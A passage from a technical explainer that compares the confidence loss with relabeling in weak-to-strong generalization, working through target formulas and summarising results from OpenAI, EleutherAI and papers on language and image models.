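| Relabeling with a hard answer | 1 | +0.1 |

The confidence loss still pulls the student toward the supervisor, though less strongly, while relabeling pushes it away. In this example, α would have to reach 0.875 for the loss to stop pulling the student toward the supervisor.

If this were the only example, the pull would lower f from 0.9 to the target of 0.6 or 0.8, and f would stay there. The student would still answer "yes", but with less confidence.

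A supervisor that is completely certain is harder to resist. Suppose the weak label is a hard "no", so w = 0, and the threshold is 0.5. While the student answers "yes", its target is

(1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α

So f moves toward α. If α is below 0.5, f crosses the threshold, the hardened prediction becomes "no", and the target drops to 0, so the student moves all the way to the supervisor's answer. If α is above 0.5, f settles at α and the student continues to disagree with the supervisor. If α is exactly 0.5, f ends up at the threshold, where any small disturbance can push it across.

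Soft labels make it easier to keep disagreeing. With a weak label w below 0.5, the target stays above 0.5 as long as

α > (0.5 − w) / (1 − w)

For w = 0.2, α only has to exceed 0.375. With the batch rule, the target has to stay above the batch's value of t.

These calculations treat each example separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them. If similar examples have correct labels, they can keep the student's answer from changing even when α is low. That may be why a weight of 0.2 was enough for Reed and colleagues to get a large gain from hard labels.

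### Comparing the methods point by point

| | Auxiliary confidence loss | Relabeling |
|---|---|---|
| When targets change | At every training step | Between rounds |
| Weight of the student's answer | Partial, up to 50% or 75% in the OpenAI experiments | Usually full, though some methods mix in the old label |
| Examples affected | All | All, or those chosen by a rule or a supervisor |
| Extra cost | Almost none | New answers and at least one more training run per round |
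| Inspection | No list of changed labels | A person can compare old and new labels before retraining |
| Free text | Difficult | Possible with whole answers |
| Protection against collapse into one class | The batch threshold | None built in, but developers can check the balance of the new labels |

With a confidence term in the loss, the target for an example can change whenever the student's prediction does. A replaced label stays the same until the next round, even if the student being trained on it would now predict something different. Both methods can reinforce the student's mistakes through confirmation bias.

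The loss also uses some held-out predictions without extra training, because during the first pass through the data the student makes each prediction before it has trained on that example's label. In the OpenAI experiments on language tasks, training lasted only two passes, so up to half of the predictions used in the loss were held out. Relabeling usually requires splitting the data and training extra students to get held-out predictions for the whole dataset.

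Relabeling gives developers more control than a confidence term over which labels change. The confidence term changes targets even where the student and supervisor agree. If both favor "yes" and the weak label is 0.7, the target at α = 0.5 becomes 0.85, which removes some of the supervisor's uncertainty. In the earlier hospital example, staff could reject a vague answer that the student proposed as a new label, whereas the confidence term would give that answer partial weight without their review.

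Developers could save the loss's targets for later inspection, but by then the student would already have trained on them.

The confidence term adds little compute because training already computes the student's predictions. A round of iterative label refinement trains two students on half the data each and a third on all of it, which takes about twice the compute of ordinary finetuning, not counting the new answers and the supervisor's comparisons.

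### Why the loss is hard to use on free text

Averaging two probabilities for "yes" is easy, but it is hard to average two worked solutions. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the loss could mix the supervisor's next token with the student's. Suppose the supervisor's solution starts with "Multiply" and the student's would start with "First". The mixed target rewards both words, but the training text continues with the supervisor's solution, so the student never trains on the rest of its own. Relabeling avoids this problem because it can replace the whole solution.

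The batch threshold is also practical only with a small number of classes. Burns and colleagues tried another loss that needs no threshold and might be easier to adapt to text. It multiplies the probabilities that the two models give each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a weak label of 0.2 and a student at 0.9, the target is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

In preliminary tests on two language tasks, this product loss consistently beat plain finetuning but did much worse than the main confidence loss.

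Later work has had the same difficulty. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, compared the confidence loss with other methods on classification tasks but left it out of their text-generation experiments, considering it inapplicable because the outputs of the weak and strong models don't line up.

### Large gains with the largest students

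The strongest evidence for the confidence term comes from the original language experiments, where it raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Burns and colleagues had tuned their methods only on smaller models and eight of the 22 datasets, so tuning on this pair of models is unlikely to explain the result.

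The benefit of the confidence term depended on the gap between the weak and strong models. Smaller students trained with it did slightly worse than those trained with plain finetuning. The term also failed to help, or did harm, on some datasets where larger models performed worse than smaller ones even when trained on ground truth.

The loss seems to work as intended. Students trained with it agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they copied fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In a few of the most successful settings, the student matched the ground truth more often than it matched its supervisor, even though it was trained on the supervisor's labels.

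The confidence loss also made it less important when training stopped. When the gap between the models was large, choosing the stopping point by ground truth instead of the weak labels added 15 points to PGR with plain finetuning, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

### When the supervisor is easy to copy

The loss was much less effective in the extreme test that put the weak label into the text of every question. It raised average PGR only from 0.002 to 0.046, compared with roughly 0.8 on the original tasks. The reported uncertainty for the 0.046 figure was 0.108, so the average gain could be due to chance, though the loss produced substantial gains on several tasks.

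The formula suggests why. Once the student copies the weak label, its hardened prediction matches the supervisor's answer, so the second term rewards it for copying more confidently. The warm-up may have made this worse, because α is close to 0 while the student is learning to copy.

Relabeling would probably fail here too. Splitting the data wouldn't help, because each held-out question would also contain its weak label. For relabeling to work, the student would have to answer the questions with the sentence containing the label removed, or before it had learned to copy the label.

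### Weaker evidence from smaller models

EleutherAI compared the confidence loss with ordinary cross-entropy, using the same 0.5B supervisor and 8B student as in its relabeling experiments. The confidence loss did better on 16 of 21 datasets. If the choice of loss made no difference, the confidence loss would do better on 16 or more datasets about 1% of the time, assuming the datasets are independent.

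But the evidence was weaker in two tests that take the size of the differences into account. The probabilities of getting a result at least as favorable by chance were 13.5% and 7.9%. So the loss usually helped, but its harms tended to be larger than its gains.

Based on the OpenAI results, we would expect a small effect. EleutherAI approximates compute as growing with the square of the number of parameters, so its two models differed in compute by a factor of about 256, while the OpenAI models spanned a factor of about ten million.

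The team also tried two other losses:

- The entropy loss uses the student's probabilities in place of its hardened prediction, much like the soft version from 2014.
- The confidence-window loss is ordinary cross-entropy that skips examples where the student is already confident.

Neither method was convincingly better than cross-entropy, even though the second skips examples and so completely removes the supervisor's influence on those examples.

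### An adaptive version for image models

A fixed α gives the student's answer the same weight whether the student is 51% or 99% sure. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, replaced the fixed weight with one that varies by image. In five tests on CIFAR-100 where students learned only from a weaker model's predictions, accuracy averaged 75.6% with ordinary distillation (training the student to match those predictions), 76.1% with the fixed weight and 76.4% with the varying weight.

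The published formula doesn't match its stated purpose, which is to rely on the student more when it is confident. Let a be the probability the student gives its own top answer and b the probability it gives the supervisor's. The formula then simplifies to

weight of the student's answer = b / (a + b)

Since a is never smaller than b, the weight never exceeds one half, and it falls as the student disagrees more confidently. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the weight is only 0.1. Changing the signs of the exponents in the paper's formula would make it 0.9, so the printed signs may be a mistake. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the gains came from trusting the student less when it confidently disagreed.

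### Tests with many classes and unfamiliar data

Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, found that the fixed-weight loss can do serious harm. Their student was CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, and smaller image models supervised it. The image dataset DomainNet has 345 classes in six visual styles, including infographics and quick drawings, and OfficeHome also has images in several styles.

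The table shows accuracy when the researchers trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image features.

| Images | Supervisor | Distillation | Fixed-weight loss | Adaptive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, average | 58.5% | 61.1% | 54.0% | 60.7% |
| DomainNet, infographics | 31.7% | 35.8% | 18.4% | 33.8% |
| DomainNet, quick drawings | 46.7% | 48.2% | 30.6% | 47.8% |
| OfficeHome, average | 58.8% | 69.0% | 70.2% | 71.5% |

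On DomainNet, the fixed-weight loss made the student worse than its supervisor on average. Most of the shortfall was in infographics and quick drawings, the two styles where the supervisor was least accurate. CLIP also recognizes quick drawings poorly without further training, so the loss may have reinforced bad guesses. A batch threshold can't easily keep the guesses balanced across 345 classes. Both losses did better on OfficeHome, where they beat distillation.

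Jeon and colleagues also found mixed results. They mostly studied supervisors that label data unlike their training data, such as photographs from new locations. On ImageNet, where the data did not differ in this way, the confidence term raised accuracy from 66.8% to 68.3%. Where the data did differ, accuracy rose by about one point on wildlife photographs and tissue scans but fell by about one point on satellite images.

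On text classification with students of 7 to 70 billion parameters, finetuning with the confidence term did worse than plain finetuning in six of seven comparisons, though never by more than 0.6 points. The large gains on OpenAI's language tasks therefore don't carry over to every language task with a bigger student.

### The closest thing to a direct comparison

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang and colleagues compared the confidence loss with a method that replaces a weak label when a classifier predicts that the student knows the answer. The table adds the results for the confidence loss to the earlier ones.

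| Supervisor | Dataset | Plain finetuning | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 77.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 65.9% | 62.2% | 68.6% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 72.0% | 73.4% | 75.1% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 88.1% | 89.5% | 90.6% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 80.9% | 82.5% | 83.4% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 81.4% | 81.3% | 83.9% |

On BoolQ with GPT-2, the confidence loss left the student below its supervisor's 64.9%, while the selective method raised it above plain finetuning.

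The comparison is unequal because the selective method also trains on ground-truth labels from ARC. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, replacing labels without the extra smoothing step beat the confidence loss by 0.7 points on SciQ, 0.6 on BoolQ and 1.8 on CosmosQA. But the control that trained on ARC without replacing any labels also beat the confidence loss, by 0.5 points on SciQ and 0.9 on CosmosQA, and matched it on BoolQ. The extra training could therefore explain much of the advantage.

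EleutherAI's experiment doesn't show how relabeling compares with the confidence loss either, because it added relabeling to a student already trained with that loss. In their main experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared their filter with other ways of selecting labels, but not with the confidence loss or relabeling.

No published study appears to compare the two methods under equal conditions. Such a test would use the same student, weak labels and training compute for both, without giving either one extra ground truth. It could also include relabeling with a fixed mixed target, such as 0.6 instead of 1 in the example above. Comparing this version with the confidence loss would show whether it matters that the targets change during training, and comparing it with ordinary relabeling would show whether partial replacement works better than full replacement.
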